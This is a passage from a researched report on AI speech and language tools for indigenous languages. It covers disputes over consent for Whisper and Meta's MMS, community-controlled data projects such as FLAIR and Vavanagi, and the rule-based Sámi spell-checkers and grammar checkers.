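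Matching the audio to the text was the difficult part, because a chapter can run to 43 minutes and a model needs short clips. The team first trained a model on existing speech data in 127 languages and used it to estimate which audio went with each verse. It then trained a better matching model on the verses where the first had been most confident. Finally, for each language, it trained a recogniser on half of the verses, used it to transcribe the other half, and discarded verses where the transcript differed too much from the text. None of these steps requires anyone who knows the language, so a small team could cover 1,107 languages, but a systematic fault in one could go unnoticed. At Te Hiku, by contrast, specialists listened to the output and stopped a model that mishandled northern *wh*.

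MMS performed well for its time, making fewer than half as many errors as Whisper on 54 languages in FLEURS despite training on a small fraction as much transcribed speech. But nearly all the recordings have a single reader, often a man, and the vocabulary comes from one religious text. For 38 per cent of the languages, the only version is dramatised, with background music.

A synthetic voice needs recordings of only one reader, so Meta could also use the same recordings to build voices. Someone who had read the gospels aloud for a Bible charity could unknowingly become the voice of a program that says anything a user types.

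### Did Meta break the charity's terms?

Pine and the two organisations behind the 2026 statement on AI and revitalisation write that Meta scraped recordings from Faith Comes By Hearing, in apparent breach of its terms, and used them to build voices for four indigenous languages of Canada. They say Meta did this without consulting any indigenous community or speaker, and without the knowledge or consent of the people whose voices it used.

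Faith Comes By Hearing's *API License Agreement* (2021) sets the terms for developers whose programs fetch recordings from the charity's servers. Developers may build apps that let people listen free of charge. Listeners may use the recordings for personal, non-commercial purposes but generally may not download them. Any other use needs further consent. Developers must also use the material only "in a way that brings glory to God". Training a speech model on 55,000 hours of downloads is hard to reconcile with these terms. Gaido and colleagues interpreted the charity's terms similarly, and left two older datasets out of their collection of openly licensed speech because both derived from its recordings, whose terms forbid commercial use and adapted versions.

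The charge is probably right, but the public documents don't prove it. Pratap and colleagues write that they downloaded the audio, but they don't specify in their account of the sources whether the files came through the charity's developer service or from its public website, where other terms may apply. The agreement also allows separate deals with particular developers, and Meta may have had one, though the team doesn't mention it in that account.

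Even a signed deal would not have resolved the main complaint. The terms protect the charity and the Bible publishers who license recordings to it. If Meta had paid for every file, the money would have gone to them, and nobody would have had to ask the four peoples in Canada. The terms could even restrict those peoples. A First Nation that wanted to use an elder's reading in an ordinary language app would have to show that the app fitted the charity's statement of faith.

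### The argument against

Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) put the case for Māori in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, a few months after Whisper came out. Willison (2023), in a post with the same title, picked out their main questions: where OpenAI got its indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make something from the data and release the result to everyone.

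Lack of consent is the most basic complaint, and it is much stronger against Meta's synthetic voices than against either company's recognisers, because a synthetic voice imitates a person. Users of a recogniser cannot normally recover the original recordings from it. In a community of a few hundred speakers, people may well recognise the reader's voice, and Pine and the two organisations report that communities fear imitations of members who have died. Asking permission would also have been fairly simple, since each recording usually has one reader and the charity or its partners presumably knew who it was.

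It is much less clear whom OpenAI should have asked before training Whisper. Te Hiku can refuse the use of its own archive, but it can't refuse for a broadcaster from another tribe who put programmes online for anyone to watch. Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku told Chandran that the communities the data came from should decide, but that doesn't settle how they would decide when their members disagree. This uncertainty was a reason for OpenAI to consult several Māori bodies, yet it seems to have consulted none. It did not respond to Chandran's request for comment.

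The law did not require permission for this training. Michael Running Wolf, who is working on a recogniser for Makah, told Chandran that companies have no legal duty to pay communities for their data or give them access to it. Federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations, but this does not help with recordings already on servers elsewhere.

A developer that releases a model openly cannot undo a mistake about consent. Te Hiku could cut off anyone who used its service for surveillance, but OpenAI cannot cut off someone who has downloaded Whisper. In its notes for users, as reproduced in Mintlify's *Model card*, OpenAI cautions against transcribing recordings of people made without their consent, but this is only advice. It also seems inconsistent with OpenAI's refusal to explain where its own recordings came from.

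Whisper gets 38.5 per cent of Māori words wrong, and people may post its transcripts online. When Radford and colleagues collected Whisper's training data, they found that older speech recognisers had produced many of the transcripts on the web, and they had to write filters to remove them. If the next company to scrape Māori is less careful, it will train on Whisper's mistakes. Duncan and colleagues put the number of highly proficient Māori speakers at about 71,000, which is enough to notice bad transcripts but not to correct them all, and many languages have far fewer.

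Faulty machine transcripts are a serious worry for languages that people mostly learn from written material. They matter much less for a language that children hear at home all day, since their parents will ignore a bad transcript. Many of the 1,107 languages in MMS are probably learned at home this way. Nobody seems to have measured how much faulty Māori from Whisper is online.

Objectors also argue that the income goes elsewhere. At an Indigenous Tech Summit in November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig warned that offshore companies will take value out of Māori communities and then sell Māori knowledge back to them (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*). This is the weakest of the complaints about Whisper and MMS. OpenAI sells Whisper as an online service, but even if all 1,381 hours were Māori, they would be 0.2 per cent of the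 training data, and the Māori market for transcription is tiny. Meta's licence for MMS does not allow commercial use.

A more plausible economic harm is that a free but poor tool could make funders less willing to pay for a good local one. This has not happened to Te Hiku so far, since the New Zealand government kept funding the station after Whisper came out. A smaller people just starting to look for funding might have more trouble.

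### The argument for release

OpenAI released Whisper as a foundation for useful applications and further research. Pratap and colleagues had a broader aim. Speech technology covered only about a hundred languages, and they wanted to bring it to many more people and help in a small way to preserve linguistic diversity. Their approach also makes commercial sense. No company would build a recogniser for a language with 20,000 speakers who mostly also know Spanish, because it would never earn back the cost, but adding that language to a model that already covers a thousand others costs very little.

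The argument is strong for languages that nobody else is serving and whose speakers want the tool, but weak for Māori, which already had a better recogniser from people accountable to Māori tribes. It also depends on the free tool working. Radford and colleagues found that, across languages, Whisper's error rate halved with every 16-fold increase in transcribed speech. At that rate, a language with 40 hours online would need 16 × 16 × 40 = 10,240 hours to cut its error rate to a quarter, and no small language has anything like that on the web. Companies can build a poor recogniser from scraped speech, but for a good one they will usually need new recordings and people to check them, which means they will need the community.

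The other argument for release is that communities can adapt what the companies give away, and there is good evidence for this. Hugging Face's *Whisper Small Maori* describes one of the smaller Whisper models, fine-tuned on the Māori part of FLEURS. A short training run cut its word error rate from 59.5 to 30.5 per cent. Some of that gain is probably illusory, because the training and test recordings come from the same four-speaker dataset, and the model may also have learned the dataset's mistakes. But the experiment took very little computing, and a community could do the same with better recordings.

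Work on Maltese was more careful. Gaido and colleagues had only 16 hours of transcribed speech, too little to train a recogniser from scratch. They used Whisper to transcribe thousands of hours of other Maltese recordings, although it had got about 81 per cent of words wrong in one Maltese test, and then filtered out the worst transcripts. A new model trained on the rest got about 24 per cent of words wrong. They could do this only because OpenAI had released Whisper under a licence that lets people reuse its output.

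A model can be adapted without having somebody's recordings in it, however, though the case for release often conflates the two. The University of Waikato team, for example, adapted open-source code for its synthetic voice but made its own Māori recordings, so it did not need scraped ones. The Waikato Herald reported that a Māori language expert from the Waikato-Maniapoto region read about 2,200 sentences for the voice, which other tribes could use as a template for voices in their own dialects. According to *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values*, a professional evaluator assessed the voice throughout, and 68 fluent speakers listened to it alongside human speech.

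Keeping code and recordings apart is harder for a people with only ten hours of tape. Training from scratch worked for Te Hiku because it eventually had thousands of hours. With ten, the usual method is to start from a model already trained on many other languages, and the more languages it was trained on, the better it tends to do. So a community that refuses to have its language in the shared model may still want one trained on everybody else's, which is the best argument the companies have.

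But a shared model can be built without scraping. Gaido and colleagues collected 950,000 hours of speech in the European Union's 24 official languages, more than OpenAI used for the original Whisper. All of it is in the public domain or under licences that allow any use with credit. Nearly half came from YouTube and had quality problems, and an uploader's open licence does not mean that a people has consented. Even so, the collection shows that a company could start with speech it has permission to use and add indigenous languages as communities agree.

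### Why nobody can simply take Māori out

In 2023 a Hugging Face user, mmitchell, proposed in *Māori language governance & removal* that Hugging Face work with Māori to clarify how others may use their data, and that somebody retrain Whisper without Māori-language data and release it again. Sanchit Gandhi, who was answering questions about the model on the site, replied that Hugging Face only hosted copies of Whisper and did not have the training data, so only OpenAI could retrain it.

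Gandhi suggested a workaround. Whisper predicts the language of a clip before transcribing it in that language, so a developer can block Māori by setting the probability of its label to zero. The block doesn't change the model's parameters, so what it learned remains, and anyone with a copy can remove the block with a line of code. The block would also make Whisper treat Māori speech as another language and produce nonsense, which is worse for a Māori speaker than a poor transcript.

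Retraining would be the proper remedy, but the labelling problem would make it unreliable. If OpenAI deleted everything labelled Māori, it might throw out hundreds of hours of English and keep Māori that its program had labelled as something else. New Zealanders also mix the two languages, so somebody would have to decide what to do with an English interview full of Māori words. A new version would also not recall the old ones, or the models that other people had already built from them.

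Mahelona joined the discussion to explain that Te Hiku was not asking for the data itself but wanted to know "what data was used, where it came from," and how OpenAI had obtained it. OpenAI could have answered at any time without retraining anything. An answer would also show whether the 1,381 hours are in Māori, and which broadcasters or speakers have grounds to complain.

### What the companies did next

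OpenAI later released a third version of the large Whisper model. Gaido and colleagues report that it was trained on 5 million hours of data, more than seven times as much as the original. As of their survey, OpenAI had still not made the data public.

Meta changed its method somewhat more. *Omnilingual ASR*, released in November 2025, presents a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which had never had one. The team used public sources and new recordings gathered through what it calls "compensated local partnerships". Paying speakers who know what they are recording for is a real improvement on downloading Bible readings. It secures the individual speaker's consent, but as the Lakota dispute shows, that may not satisfy the community. That consent also covers only the new recordings.

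Pine and the two organisations were still asking for more in June 2026, seven months later. They want community collaborators to own the data and the models outright, and companies to get clear consent from a community language authority before any open release. They also publish ten questions for communities to ask technology companies. Meta's payments do not meet the demand for ownership, since the company released the model openly. Full community ownership would rule out most of what makes such a model useful to others, because no single people can own a system trained on 1,600 languages. Ownership makes more sense for the recordings and for a version of the model tuned to one language.

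Meta also designed *Omnilingual ASR* so that a community can add its own language with only a handful of recordings. Defenders of open release have long promised something close to this, and it could let a small community build its first speech recogniser without handing its archive to anyone. An outsider who finds a few old tapes of the language online can use the feature in the same way.

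## Language data pooled under community control

A community that keeps its recordings away from technology companies still needs engineers, computers and usually more recorded speech than it has. Several projects try to meet these needs by sharing resources. First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR) shares engineers and methods among four peoples in the Americas. Vavanagi collects sentences from speakers of Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea. UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab (a research group at New York University) are backing indigenous-led teams that want to set up data commons, collections of data where the community decides together who may use them and how.

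### Five hundred phrases in Makah and Kwak'wala

Michael Running Wolf's *First Languages AI Initiative* (2023) announced FLAIR at a machine-learning conference. Running Wolf, a former engineer on Amazon's Alexa, led a consortium in 2020 that wanted to build one voice system for the Wakashan languages, spoken on both sides of the Canada–US border. One of them, Makah, had 16 living speakers at the time, according to MIT Solve's *International Wakashan AI Consortium* (2020). He runs FLAIR with Caroline Running Wolf, a citizen of the Crow Nation. SFU News' *FLAIR project at SFU harnesses AI to revive Indigenous languages* (2026) reports that Simon Fraser University in British Columbia now hosts the project. Its partners are the Makah in Washington State, the Kwakwaka'wakw of Vancouver Island, who speak Kwak'wala, the Gwich'in of the Northwest Territories and the Yawanawá of the Brazilian Amazon.

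The communities approached FLAIR. "We don't recruit," Running Wolf says in an article by Feakins (2026), *AI is helping bring Indigenous languages back from the brink*. Community members and language experts first write a curriculum. The community then puts together recordings with matching text, and FLAIR trains a system on them.

Running Wolf's speech recogniser has a much narrower task than Te Hiku Media's. He said in *How AI can help Indigenous language revitalization* (Maracle, 2024) that training an English recogniser can take 50,000 hours of speech. His team trained its own on 500 phrases in Makah and Kwak'wala that the communities chose and also use in their lessons. If ten people each read 500 phrases at three seconds a phrase, they produce about four hours of audio, which even a community with a dozen speakers might manage. The short list also avoids the problem of Makah's sentence-long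 words, because the recogniser only has to identify which of the 500 phrases was spoken.

A learner can practise at home with such a tool, but it can't transcribe an interview with an elder, because hardly anything the elder says will be on its list of phrases. Automatic transcription would save the most expert time, since a person can take up to 40 hours to transcribe one hour of audio, but SFU News presents it as a future use. FLAIR doesn't seem to have published error rates for the phrases.

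Running Wolf and Running Wolf (2024), in *Prospects and pitfalls in using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Algonquian revitalization*, write that their agreements keep the data and the intellectual property rights within the community. But Mila, a Quebec institute that has also worked with the project, promises on its page *First Languages AI Reality* that everything FLAIR learns and every tool it builds will be open source. These commitments are compatible if FLAIR releases only its methods and code, much as Te Hiku treats code and recordings differently, but they conflict if the tools include a model trained on one people's speech.

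### Twelve thousand sentences in Hula

Hula has about 10,000 speakers, in the villages of Papua New Guinea's Central Province and in towns. They keep in touch through a WhatsApp community with groups for canoe racing, church, history and language. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes how members of the language group were discussing a long-running Bible translation and wondered whether AI could speed it up. That would take a corpus of matching English and Hula sentences. A member who had a technical background but was not a web developer used AI coding assistants to build a site for collecting them. The technology has cost less than 20 US dollars.

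An administrator loads English sentences, and translators write or record them in Hula. Four reviewers, who also run the WhatsApp group, approve each translation or return it with comments. The 77 translators have produced 12,124 sentence pairs containing 9,556 different Hula words. The first 2,000 sentences took two weeks and the next 1,500 took three days.

Translators, most of whom live in the villages, earn 0.10 kina (about two US cents) per sentence from a shared prize pool. Hula people in the towns, who tend to have more money and fewer chances to speak the language, pay 10 to 100 kina each into the pool. At 0.10 kina per sentence, the whole corpus would cost about 1,200 kina, or 16 kina per translator. This is a thank-you rather than a wage, far below the hourly rate the Lakota Language Consortium paid elders. But the people who pay are also Hula, and the community keeps the corpus.

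No one has yet built a translator or speech recogniser from the corpus, though the community plans both and hopes eventually to have a voice app that people can use at markets. The corpus has fewer than half as many sentence pairs as a complete Bible would supply. Half of the sentences have eight words or fewer, and all were translated from English, so the corpus probably shows little of how people tell stories in Hula.

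Religious text in a corpus isn't always imposed by outsiders. The Hula project began because speakers themselves wanted help with the Bible, whereas Meta's use of New Testament recordings looked like an outsider's bias towards scripture.

Olewale and her or his co-authors at the University of Melbourne also propose a scale of community involvement, from consultation to community governance:

| Level | Who does what | Projects at this level |
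|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsiders consult the community and run the project | None listed |
| 2 | Members supply data or feedback, and outsiders plan and control the work | Aromanian, Khinalug |
| 3 | Members lead the daily work on a design from outside | Meher and Woirata |
| 4 | Outsiders usually start the project, and the community substantially reshapes its goals and methods | Tsuut'ina, Ladin, Nafsan |
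| 5 | The community starts, designs, runs and governs the project | Hula |

The team places a project on the scale by asking who started it, who designed it, who leads the daily work and who governs the data. The scale gives a lot of weight to design. The Tsuut'ina project ranks higher than the Meher and Woirata projects, even though community members lead the daily work in those two and only share it with outsiders in the Tsuut'ina project. The team also gave its own project the top mark, which seems fair on the facts it reports. The scale measures procedure, not results, so a Level 5 project can still produce a poor translator.

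### The incubator and Mozilla's platform

UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab met indigenous leaders, foundations, researchers and companies in New York on 22 September 2026. UNESCO published its conclusions a month later. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), UNESCO called for indigenous peoples to make decisions from the earliest stages of design instead of merely having their languages included in AI models. UNESCO also stressed that indigenous-led projects need lasting support.

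The three organisations' practical contribution is an incubator, a six-month training programme for five or six teams. The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* lists mentoring, workshops, one-to-one clinics and a final presentation to possible funders. It doesn't mention grants, whereas an earlier data commons challenge run by The GovLab and Microsoft awarded each winner 100,000 dollars, according to NYU Steinhardt. Teams will therefore finish with a proposal and still have to find the money. Applications closed on 14 August, too recently for the programme to have produced a working commons.

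Microsoft's involvement is a reason for caution after the dispute over Mapudungun, but the terms are much better than they were in 2005. In the application form, *New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures*, the organisers promise not to collect, store or use data about indigenous communities, and to have indigenous data experts judge the proposals. AIthropology Lab still finds it significant that a technology company helped convene the discussion. A company can gain from a commons without holding any data, for instance if the teams it trains write access rules that happen to suit it.

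Mozilla Data Collective is a platform for sharing datasets where, according to Olewale and colleagues, contributors govern the licence and use of their own data. Mozilla's older collection, Common Voice, instead puts donated recordings in the public domain, so anyone can train on them. On the newer platform, a community could, for example, allow schools and universities to train on its recordings and refuse everyone else, without having to build a platform of its own. But, as with Te Hiku's licence, the terms would be difficult to enforce once a company had the files. The person who uploads a dataset may also not be entitled to set terms for everyone whose language is in it.

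The three main arrangements compare as follows:

| | FLAIR | Vavanagi | Data commons incubator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | The partner community, by agreement | The Hula community, in a Google cloud database | Each team's community; the organisers hold none |
| Who may train on them | FLAIR, for the partner community | The community, which plans its own models; no public terms for others | Each commons will decide |
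| How people consent | The community approaches FLAIR and signs an agreement | Members of the WhatsApp group choose to contribute | Non-indigenous applicants need a letter of community support |
| How people withdraw | No public rule | No public rule | Each commons will decide |
| Who gets money | No public rates | Translators, 0.10 kina per sentence | Nobody; teams get training |
| What exists | Recogniser for 500 phrases | 12,124 sentence pairs | Nothing yet |

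The OCAP principles include physical possession of data, so Vavanagi's use of a Google database matters. The Hula community controls the accounts, but the data sit on Google's machines. Te Hiku avoids this by running its own computers, which costs far more than 20 dollars.

### Consent that lasts, and how to withdraw it

None of these projects seems to have published a rule on withdrawal, although the June 2026 guidance by Pine, the First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project calls for consent to continue through the release of models, training data and synthetic speech. Under the guidance, community collaborators should own the models and decide who may use any synthetic voice. Pine and the two organisations also advise communities not to rush into partnerships, to decide what the technology is for before adopting it, and to publish terms of use and block scraping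 for any language data they put online.

In short, their ten questions for technology companies are:

1. What do you intend to build, and how do you obtain consent?
2. Where did your training data come from?
3. Whom do you consult while you build?
4. Do your policies match OCAP, CARE and similar principles?
5. Do you form long-term relationships or run short projects?
6. Do qualified speakers check the quality, and how do you know that they have a mandate from their community?
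7. Who takes part in judging the risks?
8. How do you keep bad models from being released, and how do you respond to objections?
9. How do you pay communities and share the benefits?
10. What have you done for indigenous languages so far, and why?

The guidance sets no minimum for an acceptable answer, so a company with a good communications department could give pleasant-sounding answers to most of the questions. The second and sixth questions are the most useful because their answers are facts a community can check, such as the name of a website or reviewer.

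Withdrawing a recording is easy with some tools and nearly impossible with others. Smithsonian magazine's *Can A.I. Help Revitalize Indigenous Languages?* describes two developers who let participants take back their recordings at any time. Jacqueline Brixey made a Choctaw chatbot, and Danielle Boyer, an Anishinaabe roboticist, built a shoulder-mounted robot that recognises a question and plays a matching recording of a child's voice. Boyer can delete the file if a family changes its mind, but the developer of a speech recogniser such as Whisper would have to retrain the model, which is practical only if it is small and nobody else has downloaded it.

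Pooling makes it harder for a community to withdraw its data. If Makah and Kwak'wala recordings go into one shared model and the Makah later withdraw theirs, the model may get worse for the Kwakwaka'wakw. Partners would need to agree beforehand whether a withdrawal covers only future training or also models already in use. FLAIR may not face this problem if it shares only methods, but the 2020 consortium, with its single voice system, would have.

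### What speakers say they want

There is little evidence on how much speakers care about community control of language data, and most of it comes from people who already work on their languages. In 2023 Manuel Mager and colleagues interviewed community leaders, teachers and language activists about machine translation of indigenous languages. They concluded that researchers need to include native speakers and community members, to varying degrees, to make the research better and more ethical. The interviews don't show how much speakers who aren't activists care about these issues.

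Gwich'in had about 550 speakers in Canada around 2023. At about that time, Michelle Wright, who manages early learning and language at the Gwich'in Tribal Council, told Cabin Radio, a northern Canadian outlet, that learning with elders would be ideal because people learn history and stories in the same conversations. She thought computer voices could help Gwich'in people who live outside the settlement area and have no elder nearby. Boyer holds a similar view and turns down individuals who want to buy her robot, which she intends for use alongside language classes.

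Russell (2026), in *Safe Mode*, describes a program in which elders voice a wolf, a grouse and a crow that teach Northern Tutchone on a walk through a forest. The program also has a three-dimensional elder who tells stories while making snowshoes.

Vavanagi's team surveyed its users, but only eight translators responded. They gave the site a mean usability score of 73.4 out of 100, which is above average, and were lukewarm about using it often (3.4 out of 5). They valued audio because it captures correct pronunciation, and they asked for a way to enter several Hula translations of one English sentence. The team had already added voice recording because some elders were uncomfortable writing Hula. It now plans to let elders contribute by voice alone while younger people, who are less fluent but better with computers, transcribe the recordings.

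These requests are more about how a tool fits into people's lives than who holds the licence, but Sara Child, a Kwakiutl educator who has worked with the Running Wolfs, sees the two as connected. In 2023 iNaturalist, an app for identifying plants and animals, asked her for a list of plant names in Kwak'wala. After she compiled it, the organisation told her it could not upload the names. Child concluded that the tools could help, but only if somebody elsewhere decides that an indigenous language is worth supporting.

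### Who can consent for eighteen nations

The Kwakwaka'wakw consist of 18 nations with about 3,600 people, only a few per cent of whom are fluent in their language. Many of their stories belong to particular families, who pass them down. No single council can therefore consent for everyone, and even all 18 councils together might not be entitled to release one family's story.

FLAIR's 500 phrases largely avoid this difficulty. Running Wolf's example of a useful phrase is "Turn your lights off", which no family is likely to claim. The same is true of Vavanagi, whose translations of short English sentences reveal no inherited knowledge. Its 77 translators are less than one per cent of Hula speakers, but they decide little on behalf of the others. They will be deciding more if the community goes ahead with its idea of adding oral histories, songs and traditional knowledge.

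Larger models need text that does raise the question. Between 1898 and 1931 the Tlingit-English ethnologist George Hunt and the anthropologist Franz Boas compiled about 8,500 pages of Kwak'wala material. Columbia University holds the manuscripts. Daisy Rosenblum, a linguist at the University of British Columbia who works with Child, told Feakins that a language model for Kwak'wala needs about 7,000 pages of machine-readable text. On that rough estimate, the project would fall short if families withheld more than about 1,500 pages, or 18 per cent of the collection. Each family's refusal would be reasonable, but enough refusals could prevent the model from being built. Child is Hunt's great-great-granddaughter, which gives her a strong claim to be heard, but Hunt's descendants can't speak for every family whose stories he wrote down.

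The incubator handles authority less carefully. It requires non-indigenous applicants to show a trusted relationship with a community and provide a letter of support. Applicants who identify as indigenous can choose whether to include a letter about their community, though being indigenous doesn't give anyone the authority to act for a community. The GovLab announced the call on 23 July, which left about three weeks to obtain any letter, and a council that meets once a month might not have discussed the request by then. The organisers did accept drafts and let applicants send the final version later.

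Running Wolf has proposed a co-operative of tribes, or data trust, with a legal duty to protect its members' data. He told Herrera Carbajal, a journalist at ICT, that data should be treated like land, since nobody would give away an acre of their grandmother's land. A trust could afford lawyers and bargain with companies for many small peoples at once, but it would have to let its members set different conditions. There are 575 federally recognised tribes in the United States, and Traci Morris, a Chickasaw scholar of digital sovereignty, expects there could be as many approaches to AI, according to Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence*. *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, by Verhulst, Harris and colleagues, reports from a webinar with indigenous experts that a single governance model becomes a tool for top-down pressure.

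Each member of a trust would also still have to decide who speaks for it. Mohr (2026) reports in *Through data governance, tribes protect "digital land" and build tribal economies* that Morris recommends tribes write their data rules into ordinances and contracts, because leaders change. This makes the rules more stable and gives companies definite requirements to follow. The Standing Rock case shows the risk that a broad ordinance can also bind tribal members who disagree with it.

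### When contributors disagree

Vavanagi's reviewers settle disagreements about wording. They approved 91 per cent of sentences on the first translation and 8 per cent on the second. Olewale and colleagues take this as a sign that translators and reviewers agree about quality. It may also mean that the sentences are easy, or that four people who run the group set norms that members already follow. The approval rate doesn't show what speakers outside the group would think of the translations.

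The translators' request for alternative translations suggests a better way to settle some disputes. If two villages say the same thing differently, the corpus can keep both versions, and a system trained on it would learn both. The corpus already contains words borrowed from Tok Pisin, the country's main common language, such as *ketolo* for "kettle" and *lamepa* for "lamp". The reviewers regard these words as part of a wider change in the villages, where adolescents often speak Tok Pisin to one another. A stricter group might have replaced the borrowed words with older ones, leaving learners with a corpus that sounds less like the people they want to talk to.

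A dispute over whether to share something at all is harder, because a recording can't be partly published. Jared Coleman, a computer scientist whose tribal language is Owens Valley Paiute, gives the example of stories that people should tell only in winter. FirstVoices, a platform developed by the First Peoples' Cultural Council, lets each community make its site public or members-only. A members-only site would satisfy someone who objects to outsiders hearing a story, but not someone who objects to people hearing it outside winter. For material like that, leaving out whatever a rightful holder objects to seems the safest default, because a community can add a story later but can't take it back once it's online.

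### Whether control slows the work

Community control did not slow data collection in Hula, where a group with almost no budget gathered 3,500 sentences in under three weeks. It relied on existing trust and an existing WhatsApp group, which was probably faster than anything an outside team could have arranged. Other cases suggest that a lack of community control causes delays. Columbia did not pay for scans of the Hunt manuscripts until 2023, about 90 years after the last one was written. Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded Passamaquoddy stories and songs on wax cylinders in 1890, and the tribes had no access to the recordings for nearly a century.

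Community control can slow deployment. Around 2023 Pine's team at Canada's National Research Council made a synthetic voice for SENĆOŦEN, the language of the Saanich people on Vancouver Island, from recordings of a teacher called PENÁĆ. The school board's language co-ordinator called the results "quite incredible", but the board had not yet used the voice in classrooms because the community was still discussing how to use the technology. One risk is that someone could make an elder's voice say something nasty. The school already taught through SENĆOŦEN, so waiting did pupils little harm, and less than if families had come to distrust the programme.

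Communities lose more when outside help depends on giving up their data. *Not always about you* (2022) describes two communities under the invented names Elephant and Ocelot. A company offered to help Elephant if the community made its language data public or let the company own them, and Elephant agreed. Ocelot also wanted speech recognition. It had about 100 hours of recordings, collected by a professor the community trusted, but it had no government support at the time and did not know where to start. A community in Ocelot's position may have to choose between getting a tool soon on a company's terms and perhaps having no tool for years.

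Running Wolf and Pine give communities different advice about timing. At a conference in June 2026, Running Wolf compared the present to 1998, just before the internet took off, and said that tribes could take part early or let AI pass them by. He has reason to hurry, since Makah had only 16 speakers when he began. But recording speakers is more urgent than building tools. A community can record its elders now on its own terms, keep the files private, and decide about models later, when they will probably need less data than they do today.

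## Sámi writing tools and the publicly funded model

Hula speakers pay for their corpus themselves, while the Sámi, who live in northern Norway, Sweden and Finland and on Russia's Kola Peninsula, have had state money for language technology for more than twenty years. In 2004 the Norwegian government funded a project at the Norwegian Sámi Parliament, which represents the Sámi in Norway, to make the Sámi languages as easy to use on a computer as Norwegian or English. Moshagen writes in *Developing Language Technology Tools for Low-Resource Languages* that the parliament set up a development group called Divvun and put him in charge. In 2011 the group moved to UiT The Arctic University of Norway, in Tromsø, where it works with a research group called Giellatekno.

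Divvun started with North Sámi (about 25,000 speakers), Lule Sámi (1,000 to 2,000) and South Sámi (300 to 500). It released its first spell-checkers, for North and Lule Sámi, in 2007. It now offers keyboards for all eight Sámi languages, spell-checkers and dictionaries for many, and grammar checkers, machine translation and synthetic voices for some. About half the team are native speakers. *Is it possible to create computer tools for indigenous languages?*, a presentation by Divvun and Giellatekno for a United Nations forum, reported that the two groups had 11 staff between them.

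The tools are free and openly licensed, so users can correct them, as Elisa Loncon wanted for Mapudungun in 2005. The team says it builds what the language communities ask for, and *Indigenous language technology in the age of machine learning* (Moshagen, Antonsen and colleagues, 2024) reports that translators, teachers and software companies use the tools widely. There is also a little evidence from outside the team. *A comparative study of user attitudes to Sámi orthographies* (Valijärvi and Kahn) quotes a South Sámi writer who says the spell-checker from Tromsø has made it easy to write.

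Public funding has not got Sámi tools built into commercial software. When word processors moved to the cloud, they supported only the languages their makers had chosen, and Sámi writers lost their spell-checkers. Divvun can now supply an add-on, but it can't underline misspelt words or offer corrections on a right click, so it works in a separate panel beside the text. In schools, pupils with tablets could not type Sámi on an attached keyboard until Apple added Sámi layouts, and Apple does not give Divvun's spell-checker access to text typed with them. Moshagen accepts that some of these limits may exist for security. He proposes an "open language" model in which any registered developer could supply the menus and language services for any system. Under this model, the Mapuche could have released a Mapudungun version of Windows in whichever alphabet they liked.

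### From stem to inflected form

The Tromsø spell-checkers use written grammar rules instead of a trained model. To add the South Sámi noun *reerenasse* ("government"), a linguist enters it in a list of stems and marks its noun group, which links it to the endings that group takes. One of these is *-se*, which gives *reerenassese*, "to the government". The linguist writes the endings once for the whole group, so the next noun of the same type needs only one line.

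The developers then turn the stems and rules into a finite-state machine, a network of points joined by letters. To check a word, the program starts at the first point and follows one letter at a time. After *reerenasse* it reaches a point where the word may end or continue with *-se*. The misspelling *reerenasese*, with an *s* missing, has no path through the network, so the program underlines it, looks for the closest spellings that do have a path, and suggests *reerenassese*.

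Other words also change internally. *Gåetie* ("house") becomes *gåatan* ("to the house"), so somebody has to write a rule for the vowel change and decide which nouns follow it. This is labour-intensive, but Moshagen considers the effort almost negligible compared with collecting enough text for machine learning. The programming can also be reused. The team's system already covers well over a hundred languages, and adding another in its most basic form takes a minute or two, but each language still needs its own grammarian.

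A spell-checker can't catch a correctly spelled word in the wrong place, such as *reerenasse* where the sentence needs *reerenassese*. Finding such errors takes a grammar checker, which also looks at the neighbouring words. *A South Sámi Grammar Checker for Stopping Language Change* (Wiechetek and Kappfjell, 2023) describes the first one for South Sámi. The checker has rules for adjectives such as "important", which is *vihkeles* before a noun and *vihkele* after "is". The team typically developed the rules for an error type from 10 to 70 example sentences.

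On a sample containing 188 adjective errors, the checker found 86 per cent of them, and 72 per cent of its corrections were right. For negation errors the figures were 80 and 75 per cent. About a quarter of its corrections were wrong, which is a lot for a tool that learners are supposed to trust. Some mistakes had a clear cause. In "it is important to adapt the Sámi language", South Sámi puts "the Sámi language" directly after "important", and the checker wrongly changed *vihkele* to *vihkeles* because a noun followed. A linguist can add an exception for such sentences, and Wiechetek and Kappfjell expected fixes like this to bring the share of correct changes close to 90 per cent.

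### The case against web text

Wiechetek and colleagues argue that collecting online text and training a model on it would damage a language like South Sámi, because of both the amount and the quality of the text.

| Language | Words in the corpus | Misspelt words (2014 survey) | Sentences containing a non-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 2.7 billion | 0.65% | – |
| North Sámi | 35 million | – | 9.4% |
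| Inari Sámi | 3.2 million | – | 5.0% |
| South Sámi | 2 million | 9.02% | 13.4% |
| Lule Sámi | 1.2 million | 5.2% | 10.6% |

The South Sámi figures are hard to reconcile. If 9 per cent of words were misspelt, few 20-word sentences would be free of errors. Yet the later count found a non-word in only 13.4 per cent of sentences. Sentences in the corpus average fewer than seven words, and the later count misses misspellings that form other real words, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The 2014 survey may have covered less carefully edited texts. Even 13.4 per cent is far above the team's rough estimate for English, which is under 1 per cent of sentences.

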